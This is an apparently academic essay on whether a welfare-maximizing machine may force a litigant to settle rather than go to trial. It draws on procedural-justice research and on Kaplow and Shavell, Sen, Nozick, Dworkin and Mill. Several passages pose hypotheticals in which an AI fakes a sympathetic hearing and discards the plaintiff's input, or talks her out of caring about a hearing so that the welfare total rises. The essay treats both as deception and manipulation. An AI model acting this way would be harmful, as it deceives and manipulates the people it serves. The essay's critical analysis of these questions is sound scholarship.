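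Waldron's list of what this requires includes an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and reasons for the decision. That is closer to a trial than Solum's minimum, but Waldron's reason for the list doesn't seem to require everything that makes American trials expensive. An official could pay close attention to the plaintiff's point of view without a jury, a year of exchanging documents or two paid experts. The theories support her claim to a fair hearing much better than her claim to this $50,000 trial.

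### How people react to being heard

Researchers can study whether people value a hearing, though whether people are owed one is a moral question. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. In one of their experiments, students played a business game, were accused of spying on a competitor, and went through a mock trial. In the adversarial version, each side had its own lawyer, while in the inquisitorial version, one investigator presented the evidence for both sides. Students tended to rate the adversarial procedure as fairer whether they won or lost.

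Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted control over the process mainly because it might help them get a fair result. If so, being heard would have no value once the decision was final. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) with 179 undergraduates who received a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say. People therefore seem to value speaking partly because it might influence the decision and partly for its own sake.

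A student's work target is very different from a lawsuit, so the RAND study of real litigants, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Lind and colleagues, 1990), is more relevant. The researchers interviewed 286 litigants in personal injury cases in three state courts. Their cases had ended in trials, court-ordered arbitration, judicial settlement conferences or private settlements. Litigants tended to see trials and arbitration hearings as fairer than settlement procedures. Their judgments depended heavily on whether the procedure seemed dignified, careful and unbiased, and much less on how much they won or how long the case took.

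The researchers didn't assign litigants to procedures at random, so the people who went to trial may have differed from those who settled. The arbitration was also generally non-binding, so a litigant who disliked the award could still ask for a trial. Even so, arbitration's good ratings suggest that people can feel heard without a full trial. Settlement conferences, in which judges often deal mainly with the lawyers, gave many litigants little chance to speak.

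Fair treatment may also benefit other people. Tom Tyler, a psychologist whom Solum quotes, concluded that people accept rules mainly because they think the authorities made them fairly, and less because they like their content. Solum also quotes research on spouse assault that links fair treatment during punishment to later obedience. If a hearing makes the losing side more likely to obey a judgment, that benefit belongs partly in the outside benefits, e, and including that part in v would count it twice.

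### Feeling heard without being heard

The same research can help people who want to manipulate litigants. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, Robert MacCoun (2005) calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because people care so much about having a voice and being treated politely that an authority can win their acceptance by appearing fair, while giving them poor results or ignoring what they say. Similarly, according to Hirschl's *Fair Process Matters*, letting the public help draft a constitution can raise support for it, whether or not their participation changes the text, because the process appears fair.

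This is a particular danger with a machine that maximizes welfare. Suppose it could give the plaintiff a sympathetic interview for $100, discard everything she said, and leave her as satisfied as a trial would have. If the machine measured v by her satisfaction, it would rate the fake hearing as just as good as a trial, and cheaper. But she may have wanted a decision-maker to consider her argument, and if so, she didn't get what she wanted, however she feels. Kaplow and Shavell's broad definition of well-being covers that wish, so a welfarist can object to the deception too. The machine would need to ask her what she wants from a hearing, because a satisfaction survey afterwards wouldn't distinguish a fake hearing from a real one.

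### How large is v?

The experiments are good evidence that v is above zero for many people. They give very little evidence of whether it is $500 or $50,000, because the researchers recorded ratings of fairness and satisfaction, and nobody had to give up money for a hearing. A litigant might rate a trial as much fairer than a settlement and still not pay $1,000 to have one. Gross and Syverud's interviews with attorneys suggest that a very large v may be unusual in ordinary damages cases, at least as lawyers see them.

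The RAND results also suggest that the plaintiff's v may overstate what a trial adds, because it compares a trial with a settlement that gives her no hearing at all. If a shorter hearing would give her most of the same value, the trial itself adds much less. Suppose v is $30,000, and a short, binding hearing would be worth $20,000 to her apart from the result. Suppose also that this hearing would give her the same 50% chance of winning and cost each side $4,000 and the public $2,000.

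| | Settlement at $45,000 | Short hearing | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, including hearing value | +$45,000 | +$66,000 | +$60,000 |
| Defendant | −$45,000 | −$54,000 | −$70,000 |
| Public | $0 | −$2,000 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $0 | +$10,000 | −$20,000 |

She, the defendant and the public would all prefer the short hearing to the trial, and it also gives a higher total than the settlement. A machine that compared only the trial and the settlement would have forced her to settle and missed the best result. She would choose the short hearing over the trial if being heard there was worth more than $14,000 to her. Below that figure, she would choose the trial, and her choice would again conflict with maximizing the total.

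The $20,000 is invented, and these researchers didn't attempt the kind of study needed to find the real figure. Such a study would have to offer people with real claims a choice between a settlement, a short hearing and a trial, vary the payments, and separate the wish to be heard from optimism about winning. In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters examine how much the public values participating in government agencies' decisions, but commenting on a regulation is very different from arguing about money that a former partner owes you. Even an accurate average wouldn't be enough to justify overriding a particular plaintiff. If v averaged $10,000 across all litigants, it could still be much higher for most of those who refused decent offers, since people who care a great deal about being heard are more likely to refuse.

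## Whether a sum of welfare can include the right to a trial

A machine that measured the plaintiff's hearing value, v, with perfect accuracy would still give her no right to a trial. If v were $30,000, the machine would weigh it against the trial's $50,000 cost and make her settle. People who believe in the right want it to protect her even after the machine has counted v. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell argue against giving such principles any weight of their own. Their most striking reason is that anyone who does so must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody.

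The argument also applies to principles such as making the punishment fit the crime. It does not apply to many principles about the distribution of income, because a welfarist can already favour helping the poor.

### A town that would be better off without the right

The simpler of their two arguments uses cases in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose everyone in a town will be a plaintiff once and a defendant once in disputes like the worked case, with v always at $30,000, and everyone pays an equal share of the court costs. The town could settle every case at $45,000, or it could let plaintiffs insist on a trial, which all of them would do.

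Each person gains $15,000 by insisting on a trial as a plaintiff, because she gives up $15,000 for a hearing worth $30,000. But she loses $25,000 as a defendant and pays $10,000 in taxes. Apart from luck in court, everyone ends up $20,000 worse off with the right than without it. A lawmaker who thought the right was worth more than $20,000 per case, in addition to v, would still uphold it.

Unlike the people in this town, the real plaintiff won't be the defendant next year, and at v = $30,000 she gains from her trial. Kaplow and Shavell concede that real legal rules rarely make everyone better off, but they reply that a principle has to hold up in every case, including imaginary ones. They add that applying the Golden Rule or Kant's categorical imperative also means imagining yourself in the other person's position. They admit that no one can prove by logic alone that it is wrong to choose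 rules that hurt everyone.

### The general proof

*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) drops the assumption that people are in the same position. Its proof has four steps.

1. Suppose a planner gives the right some weight of its own. Then there must be two situations in which everyone is equally well off, but the planner prefers one because it respects the right. If no such pair existed, well-being would decide every comparison.
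2. Take the situation that violates the right and make everyone in it slightly better off, for example by saving a little on administration and sharing out the money.
3. If the improvement is small enough, the planner still prefers the situation that respects the right.
4. Everyone is now better off in the situation that the planner rejects, so the planner violates the Pareto principle.

Let Z be the planner's ranking, f the fair situation, and u the unfair one. Everyone's well-being is the same in both, but Z(f) > Z(u). Let u + ε be the unfair situation with a little more money for everyone. If ε is small enough, Z(f) > Z(u + ε), even though everyone prefers u + ε to f.

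Suppose that in the plaintiff's case, with v still at $30,000 and the public counted as one person, a machine that costs $20,000 to run forces a settlement instead of a trial. It collects $70,000 from the defendant and $10,000 from the public, pays the plaintiff $60,000 and uses the remaining $20,000 to cover its running costs. Everyone is exactly as well off as with a trial. Then the running costs fall to $17,000, and the plaintiff, the defendant and the public share the $3,000 saving.

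| | Trial | Forced settlement, machine costs $20,000 | Forced settlement, machine costs $17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, including hearing value | +$60,000 | +$60,000 | +$61,000 |
| Defendant | −$70,000 | −$70,000 | −$69,000 |
| Public | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$9,000 |
| Total welfare | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$17,000 |
| Planner's score, with the right worth $5,000 | −$15,000 | −$20,000 | −$17,000 |

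The planner chooses the trial, although the cheaper settlement would leave each of the three $1,000 better off. Giving the right less weight doesn't solve the problem. Even if the planner valued the right at only $3, it would still choose the trial over a settlement that left each of them $0.50 better off.

The third step assumes continuity, meaning that the planner's ranking has no sudden jumps. Kaplow and Shavell (2000) explain in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* that without this assumption, the tiniest saving could outweigh any amount of unfairness. A planner could escape the proof by using the right to a trial only to break exact ties, but Kaplow and Shavell say they wouldn't take such a principle seriously. The proof still applies to a planner who would accept a trillion units of unfairness to save one unit of cost, because that ranking satisfies continuity.

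### Counting the taste, or changing it

Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fair procedure as part of well-being, so they treat how strong that taste is as an empirical question and wouldn't let a planner assume that everyone has the "correct" taste. A machine that followed their approach would have to include v in its sum.

It would also have to count tastes that look less respectable. Suppose $20,000 of the plaintiff's $30,000 is pleasure at watching her former partner suffer on the witness stand. The law professor Howard Chang argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that a theory based on equal concern for everyone should exclude malicious preferences. His approach would count only the $10,000 she places on telling her own story. That is less than $15,000, so a planner using this figure would conclude that she loses by refusing the $45,000, although she would feel that she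 gains.

Changing her taste might also cost a machine less than satisfying it. Suppose that for $1,000 it could talk her out of caring about a hearing, so that v fell to zero and she took the $45,000. Whether this raises total welfare depends on whether we count v as a gain from being heard, as the worked case does, or as a loss from going unheard. That choice hasn't mattered until now because a trial is $20,000 worse than a settlement either way.

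| Total welfare when v starts at $30,000 | v is a gain from being heard | v is a loss from going unheard |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | −$20,000 | −$50,000 |
| Forced settlement | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Change her taste, then settle | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

If v is a gain, a machine that can force a settlement has no reason to change her taste, but one that can only persuade her does, since a trial would lower the total by $19,000 more. It could do even better by making her love trials, if that cost little, because raising v to $100,000 would turn the trial into a net gain of $50,000.

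If v is a loss, changing her taste gives a higher total than either a trial or a forced settlement. The more she cares about being heard, the more the total rises when the machine makes her stop caring. At v = $60,000, the total would be −$50,000 with a trial, −$60,000 with a forced settlement, and −$1,000 with a change of taste.

In *The Grounds of Welfare* (2003), the legal philosopher Jules Coleman criticizes Kaplow and Shavell for leaving it ambiguous whether satisfying a preference means bringing about what a person wants or making the person feel satisfied. If welfare is a feeling, the persuaded plaintiff has lost nothing. If welfare is getting what she wants, whether she has lost anything depends on which preference we count, the one she had before the machine spoke to her or the one she has now, and a rule to maximize welfare doesn't specify which.

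Kaplow and Shavell's own work suggests one reason for restraint. They think societies teach fairness because guilt and pride make people behave better when they could get away with cheating. An AI system that talked everyone out of caring about fair treatment might therefore make business partners less honest. This is a good welfarist argument against changing a whole population's taste for fairness, but it does little to protect one plaintiff, because changing her taste alone would hardly affect anyone else's honesty.

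### What the proof leaves open

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the mathematics of the proof but argue that it establishes less than its title states. According to the response by Kaplow and Shavell (2004), the critics agree that the result holds within a single society, where people's preferences are fixed. But theorists usually define welfarism more strictly, as using the same formula for well-being whatever people's preferences are. Two societies could each consider only well-being and still weigh it differently because of some other fact. Ruling that out takes further assumptions, such as transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

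Kaplow and Shavell agree but call the point irrelevant to their purpose. They argue that the proof applies to people who believe in retribution or a right to sue, because those people want their own society to consider more than well-being. That is a fair answer, but the objection suggests a way to favour the plaintiff without violating the Pareto principle.

Suppose a planner counts the plaintiff's well-being two and a half times because she has brought a serious claim. At v = $30,000, her $15,000 gain from a trial counts as $37,500, which outweighs the $35,000 loss to other people. The planner therefore allows the trial, but would still never choose an option that was worse for everyone. Kaplow and Shavell's formal result permits such weights, and they note that it would even allow a planner to favour Joe because he is tall. However, the weights protect the plaintiff's share of welfare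 rather than her trial, so this planner would prefer to cancel the trial and make the defendant pay her an extra $20,000.

Jeremy Waldron's *Locating Distribution* (2003) questioned where distribution belongs in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, and they responded the same year. Their line between distribution and fairness is hard to draw in a lawsuit. A right to a trial partly determines who bears which costs, so one could defend it as a principle of distribution.

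Coleman's more basic complaint is that Kaplow and Shavell define fairness as whatever matters apart from well-being. Their definitions imply that pursuing fairness can reduce well-being, but also that pursuing well-being can reduce fairness, and the proof doesn't show which loss is worse. Philosophers who defend rights have long known that respecting them can reduce well-being. Their standard example is refusing to punish an innocent person even when the punishment would make everyone else safer.

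He is right that the proof doesn't refute rights by itself, but the two losses aren't quite symmetrical. A right that makes everyone worse off also harms the person it was supposed to protect, so Kaplow and Shavell can reasonably ask whom it is for.

Coleman answers that people have an interest in directing their own lives as well as in getting what they want. He thinks any account of welfare that explained why welfare matters would also explain why fairness does. The plaintiff might therefore have an interest in deciding what to do about her claim, and v, which measures what she wants, doesn't capture that interest. But Coleman's answer doesn't give a machine a way to compare that interest with $50,000.

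### A right that the plaintiff can waive

In the theory Chang (2000) proposes in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, fairness determines the default, which here would be the plaintiff's trial, and only an option that everyone prefers can replace it. The townspeople could all agree to give up the right to a trial, and the three parties in the proof's example could accept the settlement that leaves each of them $1,000 better off. Chang concludes that Kaplow and Shavell have shown a conflict only with rights that people can't waive.

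Chang's theory violates continuity. With the offer fixed at $45,000, the right has no force at v = $14,999, because everyone would be better off settling. At v = $15,001, it overrides any loss to other people. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a trivial change in one person's position could change the whole basis of a decision. Such a switch seems less odd for a right that works by consent. A homeowner who would sell for $300,001 but not for $299,999 has an equally sharp threshold, and few people would take the house from her at the lower price.

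The theory also violates independence, which says that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third that nobody will choose. Kaplow and Shavell call this "absurd" and illustrate it with three regimes. In regime A, Bill is rich and everyone else is close to starving. Regime B makes everyone else much better off but violates a trivial right of Bill's, which costs him one cent. Regime C violates no rights and makes everyone except Bill better off than in A, while Bill loses heavily. Everyone prefers B to C. They say Chang would have to choose A over B because of Bill's right, B over C because everyone prefers it, and C over A because total welfare is higher.

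Chang replies that no reasonable theory would give Bill such a right. This answers the Bill example, but another example could have the same circular pattern. Chang's better reply is that an option nobody chooses can still matter if people are entitled to it. In litigation, for example, what counts as an acceptable settlement depends on a trial that may never happen.

If the plaintiff can waive her right to a trial, the proof doesn't give a machine grounds to override her in the conflict zone, where she prefers a trial and so wouldn't waive the right.

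The waiver reply is weaker if she is mistaken about her chances. At v = $5,000, everyone, including her, would be better off on average with the settlement than with a trial, but she will refuse to waive her right if she wrongly puts her chances at 80%. Kaplow and Shavell would go by her actual well-being. Chang avoids the problem by assuming that people's preferences contain no factual mistakes. To defend her right in this case, we would have to argue that people should be allowed to make costly mistakes about their own claims, because appealing to unanimous preferences wouldn't help.

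### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen had already found a conflict between rights and the Pareto principle in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

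Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Three comparisons follow:

- Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, by Lewd's right.
- Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, by Prude's right.
- Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both men prefer that.

Every option is worse than one of the others, so there is no best choice. Sen proved more generally that no method of social choice can work for every possible set of preferences, satisfy the Pareto principle, and also give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. The conflict wouldn't arise if each man cared only about his own reading, because both could then have their way.

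Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, whereas Kaplow and Shavell use a similar conflict to reject giving rights weight independent of welfare. They point out that in Sen's example one man's reading affects the other's well-being, and that Sen's version of liberty stops the two men from trading their rights when both would benefit.

### The paradox in a lawsuit

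The same cycle can appear in the plaintiff's case. Suppose v is $30,000, an apology would be worth $20,000 to her, and the wounded pride of making one would be as bad for the defendant as losing $10,000.

| | Plaintiff, including hearing and apology | Defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | +$60,000 | −$70,000 |
| Settlement at $45,000 | +$45,000 | −$45,000 |
| Settlement at $45,000 with an apology | +$65,000 | −$55,000 |

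If she has the right to choose a trial over a plain settlement, the trial ranks above the plain settlement. If he has the right not to apologize, the plain settlement ranks above a settlement with an apology. The trial therefore ranks above the settlement with an apology. But they both prefer that settlement to the trial, and so does the public, which would save $10,000.

Sen's example doesn't fit perfectly, because reading a book is a personal matter, even if others disapprove, while a trial makes an unwilling opponent spend money and risk a judgment. If the defendant had the same right to decide between the trial and the plain settlement, the plaintiff's right would require the trial and his would require the settlement, so the two rights would contradict each other even without the Pareto principle.

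Her right looks more personal if we describe it as a right not to have anyone else sign away her claim. The defendant has the same protection, since nobody can sign a settlement for him. But a short hearing could respect this narrower right, so it doesn't show that she may insist on a $50,000 trial.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested a solution in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). Under his rule, a person waives a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome the person likes no better than the one the right was meant to prevent. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will use his right to read it, which Prude likes even less. Prude therefore gives up his right and reads it himself. In the lawsuit, the defendant gives up his right not to apologize, because otherwise the plaintiff would take him to trial.

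Sen objected that such bargains might not be feasible, which Chang considers a practical point rather than an ethical one. The objection is weaker in litigation. Nobody could easily check whether Prude had read the book, but a court can enforce a settlement, and the defendant can sign his apology before the plaintiff drops her claim.

Robert Nozick argued instead, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that any social ranking applies only to the options that remain. The rights themselves don't rank outcomes. The plaintiff and the defendant may trade an apology for a settlement, but nobody may assume they have. If she insists on a trial and he refuses to apologize, a machine built on Nozick's view could promote welfare only in how it ran the trial, for example by finding a cheaper courtroom.

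Gibbard's rule and Nozick's give different results when someone refuses a deal he would prefer. Suppose the defendant would be $15,000 better off apologizing than going to trial, but won't apologize. Nozick would let the trial go ahead, even though it is worse for everyone. Gibbard's rule infers a waiver from the defendant's preferences, so a machine applying it would treat his right as waived while he was still refusing. Coleman's objection to an older argument about efficiency also applies here. Preferring a deal isn't the same as consenting to it, since people sometimes refuse what they would prefer, often because they think accepting it would be wrong.

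## Whether a right can stand against a larger total

At v = $30,000, forcing the plaintiff to settle costs her $15,000 and saves other people $35,000. Some philosophers deny that this $20,000 net gain determines whether anyone may force her. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the best-known reason, John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A sensible person puts up with the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society. But unlike the dentist's patient, who gets the healthy tooth, the plaintiff would get none of the $35,000.

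The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare, quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), replied that equal concern for separate people means giving equal weight to their interests, which is what utilitarians do. The defendant is a separate person too, and he gets nothing from her hearing. So Rawls's point alone can't explain why she may cost the defendant $25,000 but a machine may not cost her $15,000.

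### Constraints and trumps

Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that rights limit what we may do to people. He calls these limits side constraints and contrasts them with a "utilitarianism of rights," which aims to minimize total violations. Someone with that aim might punish an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people. A side constraint against punishing the innocent would forbid this, even though the mob would then violate more rights. Similarly, a machine that maximized the number of fair hearings might cancel the plaintiff's hearing to make room for ten others, which a constraint against closing people's claims would prevent.

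Nozick uses Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means to answer the charge that it is irrational to care about a right yet refuse to minimize violations of it. He argues that a tool is still a tool even if it is lent on the condition that the borrower not use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough. By the same reasoning, a machine that respected the plaintiff's right only until the savings reached some figure would still be treating her as a resource. But stopping someone from imposing costs isn't obviously the same as using her, and Nozick doesn't rule out force against an innocent person who endangers others.

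Dworkin describes rights as trumps. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, he distinguishes them from collective goals such as economic efficiency, which can justify giving one person less whenever the community gains more overall. A right counts in favour of a decision even when the decision sets back some goal. In an exchange published in 1971, Dietl and McClellan objected that hardly any rights are absolute, since people limit even free speech for good reasons. The three disagreed about what those reasons are. Dworkin accepted that a right can be overridden to protect competing rights, which are weighty because of what is at stake for each individual, but not to secure benefits that are small for each person and weighty only because many people share them.

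If ten million taxpayers share the $10,000 public cost of the plaintiff's trial, each pays a tenth of a cent. On Dworkin's view, that saving can't justify overriding a right, however many taxpayers there are. The defendant's $25,000 loss is serious for one person, but he has a competing right only if he is entitled not to face a claim that may well be valid.

However, Dworkin's trump protects only a minimum of legal procedure. He discusses an English case in which an anonymous informer falsely accused a woman of cruelty to her children. She sued a child-protection charity to learn the informer's name, and the House of Lords refused because naming the informer might deter others from coming forward. Dworkin thinks judges may consider such consequences if they give the risk of injustice its proper weight. *Taking Rights Seriously* and his later work leave a lot of room for this kind of weighing.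 For that reason, *Dworkin's theory of rights in the age of proportionality* calls the label "trumps" misleading and argues that his theory supports balancing rights against other interests. The plaintiff's trump might therefore prevent a court from denying her a hearing but not from shortening it.

### Doing justice at other people's risk

Nozick also asks who may impose risks on others in order to do justice. He imagines a world without a state, where people may enforce their own rights. If a man there consults tea leaves, decides that you have wronged him and comes to punish you, other people may surely stop him. But it is hard to say how reliable his method would have to be before they had to leave him alone.

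Every method of punishment will sometimes punish an innocent person, so anyone who says it is better to free any number of guilty people than to punish one innocent person should oppose punishment altogether. Stricter safeguards lower your risk of being wrongly punished, but they also weaken deterrence and raise your risk of being a victim of crime. People weigh these risks differently. Nozick concludes that people must tolerate methods about as reliable as the one they prefer, though they may forbid much riskier ones. On this view, the plaintiff couldn't reject a short hearing just because a trial was slightly more accurate.

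Nozick adds two conditions that apply to a machine. The first is that people are entitled to information showing that a procedure is reliable and fair before anyone uses it on them, and they may resist if they don't get it. A machine that couldn't explain how it chose $45,000 would fail this condition.

The second condition is that if you know an act will violate someone's rights unless a certain fact is true, you may not act until you have checked, from the best feasible position, that it is true. If the defendant owes either the full $100,000 or nothing, forcing him to pay $45,000 is certain to wrong either him or the plaintiff. Knowing that half of such claims are valid isn't the same as checking this one. A court that hears the case may also get it wrong, but it has at least tried to find out whether the claim is valid.

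Nozick is unsure whether this second condition gives a right to the person acted on. A man who punishes a guilty person based on tea leaves may violate none of that person's rights and still act wrongly, because he was in no position to know of the guilt. This doesn't solve Dworkin's puzzle about punishing a man without trial when we are certain he is guilty, because in that case we do know.

The state that forbids the plaintiff to collect her own debt may also owe her compensation. Nozick holds that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must compensate anyone whom the ban seriously disadvantages. If they stop a person with epilepsy from driving, they should pay the extra cost of taking taxis instead of running a car. If they stop people from enforcing their own rights, the cheapest way to compensate them is probably to enforce those rights for them.

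If taxpayers owe the plaintiff a way to enforce her claim because they have forbidden her to take the money herself, at least part of the $10,000 public cost is a debt to her rather than a harm she does to them. They needn't pay for everything, since collecting the money herself would have had its own costs, and a short hearing might be enough.

Varden (2009) argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that compensation can't make up for infringing the procedural rights of people who never consented. If she is right, an AI system couldn't justify a forced settlement merely by making it generous.

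Some threats to go to trial deserve less protection than others. Nozick describes a neighbour who plans an ugly building only to get you to pay him not to build it. You would be just as well off if such deals were impossible, so he thinks the neighbour may charge only for what he gives up by not building, which is nothing. A plaintiff who knows that her claim is worthless and wants only to be bought off is in much the same position. The plaintiff with a plausible claim and a v of $30,000 would give up something real. But both plaintiffs could present a machine with exactly the same demand.

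### What Mill's principle protects

Mill argues in *On Liberty* that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. At v = $5,000, the plaintiff loses $10,000 by refusing the offer. A machine could warn her and argue with her, but under Mill's principle it couldn't stop her for her own sake, because the $15,000 she gives up on average is hers to risk.

The $35,000 cost to other people is different because they did not consent, but the principle doesn't automatically allow a machine to stop her from imposing it. Of that amount, $25,000 is the defendant's average loss, which differs greatly between defendants who owe the money and those who don't. Suppose, as before, that half of these claims are valid and that courts decide four in five correctly.

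| | Defendant owes $100,000 | Defendant owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average award at trial | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| His legal fees | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Average cost of a trial to him | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Compared with paying $45,000 | $55,000 worse off | $5,000 better off |

On these figures, the only defendants her refusal harms are those who owe her the money. A defendant who owes nothing does slightly better at trial than by paying the settlement he offered, though he would have done better if she had never sued. It would be strange to force her to settle to protect people from paying their debts. Defendants could more reasonably complain about the fees, but one who owes the money could have avoided them by paying. The clearest harm to others is therefore the $10,000 in public costs.

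Mill treats harm to others as necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. He points out that people who succeed in a crowded profession or a competitive examination benefit from other people's losses, and that society rightly lets them unless they use means such as fraud or force. A lawsuit fits less well, since the defendant didn't choose to compete. But the reason for permitting lawsuits is similar, because a society can benefit from open contests even when particular ones are wasteful.

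### When one trial delays another

The plaintiff's trial also delays other people's cases, because courts have a limited number of judges and days. Suppose her trial takes five days and 60 people are waiting behind her, each losing $40 per day of delay. Their combined loss of $12,000 raises the trial's total cost from $50,000 to $62,000, and the hearing value she would need for a trial to raise total welfare rises by the same amount.

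Under Dworkin's distinction, 60 small losses don't add up to a competing right. But suppose one of the people waiting is in jail without a conviction. His loss of five more days in a cell is serious without adding anyone else's, and he has a right to a hearing too. Requiring the machine to respect rights doesn't remove the conflict, since hearing either person first delays the other.

It isn't clear how much of this delay is the plaintiff's fault, because no single trial creates a long queue. Nozick discusses a similar problem, in which many acts are each safe enough to allow but dangerous together. He says people may act against the total danger, but without a state nobody is entitled to pick which individuals must stop. They could all agree to hand out permits at random, but each would gain by staying out of the agreement while the others kept to it.

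Rawls and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle of fairness that might help here. Under this principle, people who restrain themselves in a fair cooperative scheme can demand similar restraint from anyone who benefits from it. The plaintiff can get a trial fairly soon only because almost everyone else settles, so perhaps she should settle too.

Nozick rejects the principle with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public-address system, which each resident runs for a day to entertain the others. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, and now it is your turn, but he denies that you owe your neighbours a day you would rather spend elsewhere. His example is persuasive about benefits people never asked for, but less so about courts, which the plaintiff chose to use. A simpler reason to doubt that she owes other litigants a settlement is that most of them settled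 because it suited them, not to save the court's time.

A court could ration its time without adding up anyone's welfare. Suppose it has ten days, the plaintiff needs all ten, and ten other people with equally serious claims need one day each.

- **A queue** hears people in order of arrival. If she arrived first, she gets her trial and the other ten get nothing.
- **Equal shares** give each of the 11 people about nine-tenths of a day. The others lose little, while she loses most of her trial.
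- **A lottery** could draw names until the time runs out. She would be heard only if her name came first, a chance of 1 in 11, and each of the others would have a 10 in 11 chance. A coin toss between her and the group would give everyone a chance of one half.
- **A priority rule** compares claims one at a time and hears the most serious first. It would put the man in jail ahead of her, but it can't choose among equally serious claims.

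All four methods are impartial in some sense, yet they lead to very different results, so equality rules out favouritism but doesn't settle which method the court should use. Equal shares seem best if a day is long enough for a meaningful hearing, because nobody is shut out. If some claims can't be heard properly in a day, the court has to decide whether ten people should count for more than one, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some kind of adding up.

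None of these methods determines how many judges a society should pay for. Dworkin would let a democratic majority decide the related question of how accurate trials should be, provided that everyone faces roughly the same risks and the rules don't burden a distinct group. That seems reasonable for court budgets too. But a rule that always put small claims last could fail these conditions, since poor people probably bring more of them.

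These answers ration when a person is heard and for how long. Scarcity is a good reason to give the plaintiff a later date or a shorter hearing, but a much weaker reason to accept the defendant's $45,000 on her behalf, because a short hearing would free most of the court time that settling would.

### A firm rule for the sake of welfare

A welfarist might also want to protect someone who chooses a risky contest from being overridden. Mill based his harm principle on human welfare rather than abstract rights. He thought it served welfare in the long run, partly because outsiders who interfere in personal choices tend to do it badly, and partly because people develop their judgment by using it.

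Rule utilitarians turn this into a general theory. In one popular version, an act is right if general acceptance of a rule requiring it would improve average welfare. *Taking Rights Seriously* notes that such a theory can produce firm rights. If the best rule requires officials to protect free speech whatever the effect on other goals, an official who follows it doesn't recalculate welfare for each speaker.

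Suppose an AI system oversees 10,000 disputes a year and could raise total welfare by $20,000 in each of 100 cases by forcing a settlement. Judged one at a time, these overrides gain $2 million. But if defendants know that plaintiffs can be forced to settle, they have less reason to offer fair settlements or to avoid wrongdoing. A firm rule against overriding produces the larger total if the resulting extra harm averages $250 per dispute, or $2.5 million overall, but not if it averages $150, or $1.5 million.

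The answer depends on a figure that nobody has measured. Dworkin similarly criticizes utilitarian defences of the right not to be framed for a crime. He says their supporters have no direct evidence that upholding the right maximizes welfare in the long run, and reason backwards from a moral conviction they already hold.

Another objection is that a welfarist should break even a good rule whenever breaking it would clearly do more good. This has some force for a judge who faces one extraordinary case, but less for a machine that uses the same method in thousands of cases, because its exceptions form a rule that lawyers will eventually discover.

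The welfarist defence also doesn't protect every right. In the town where everyone had a v of $30,000, the right to insist on a trial left each person $20,000 worse off, so the defence would work only if the right's side effects were worth more than that. A rule that guaranteed a short hearing would depend much less on side effects, because in the earlier example with the same v, the hearing raised the total by $10,000 compared with a settlement.

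### How large a loss would be enough?

Few people think the plaintiff should have her trial if it would somehow cause thousands of deaths. One response is that a right holds until the loss to others reaches a threshold, and then gives way. Nozick mentions the possibility that side constraints yield to prevent "catastrophic moral horror" but says he hopes largely to avoid the question.

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If it is $100,000, the plaintiff keeps her right when her refusal costs others $99,999 but loses it at $100,001. Nozick finds the same problem in deciding how much risk people may impose on others. He suggests that a line on a continuous scale will almost always look arbitrary unless some separate consideration explains its position, and he admits that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory that does this.

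A threshold also needs rules about what to count. A loss of $200,000 might ruin one family or cost 200,000 taxpayers a dollar each, and Dworkin would treat these very differently. It also matters whether we count trials separately or together. A trial like the plaintiff's costs other people $35,000, so one falls below a $100,000 threshold, but ten counted together exceed it. A machine managing an entire court could cross almost any threshold by treating a year's cases as a single decision.

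Defendants could also exploit the threshold. With the offer at $45,000 and the odds unchanged, the plaintiff's refusal costs other people $15,000 plus whatever the defendant spends on lawyers. If her right lapsed once that total passed $100,000, the defendant could end it by planning to spend more than $85,000. Her right would therefore be weaker against a richer defendant. A sensible threshold would have to exclude costs that the defendant can inflate.

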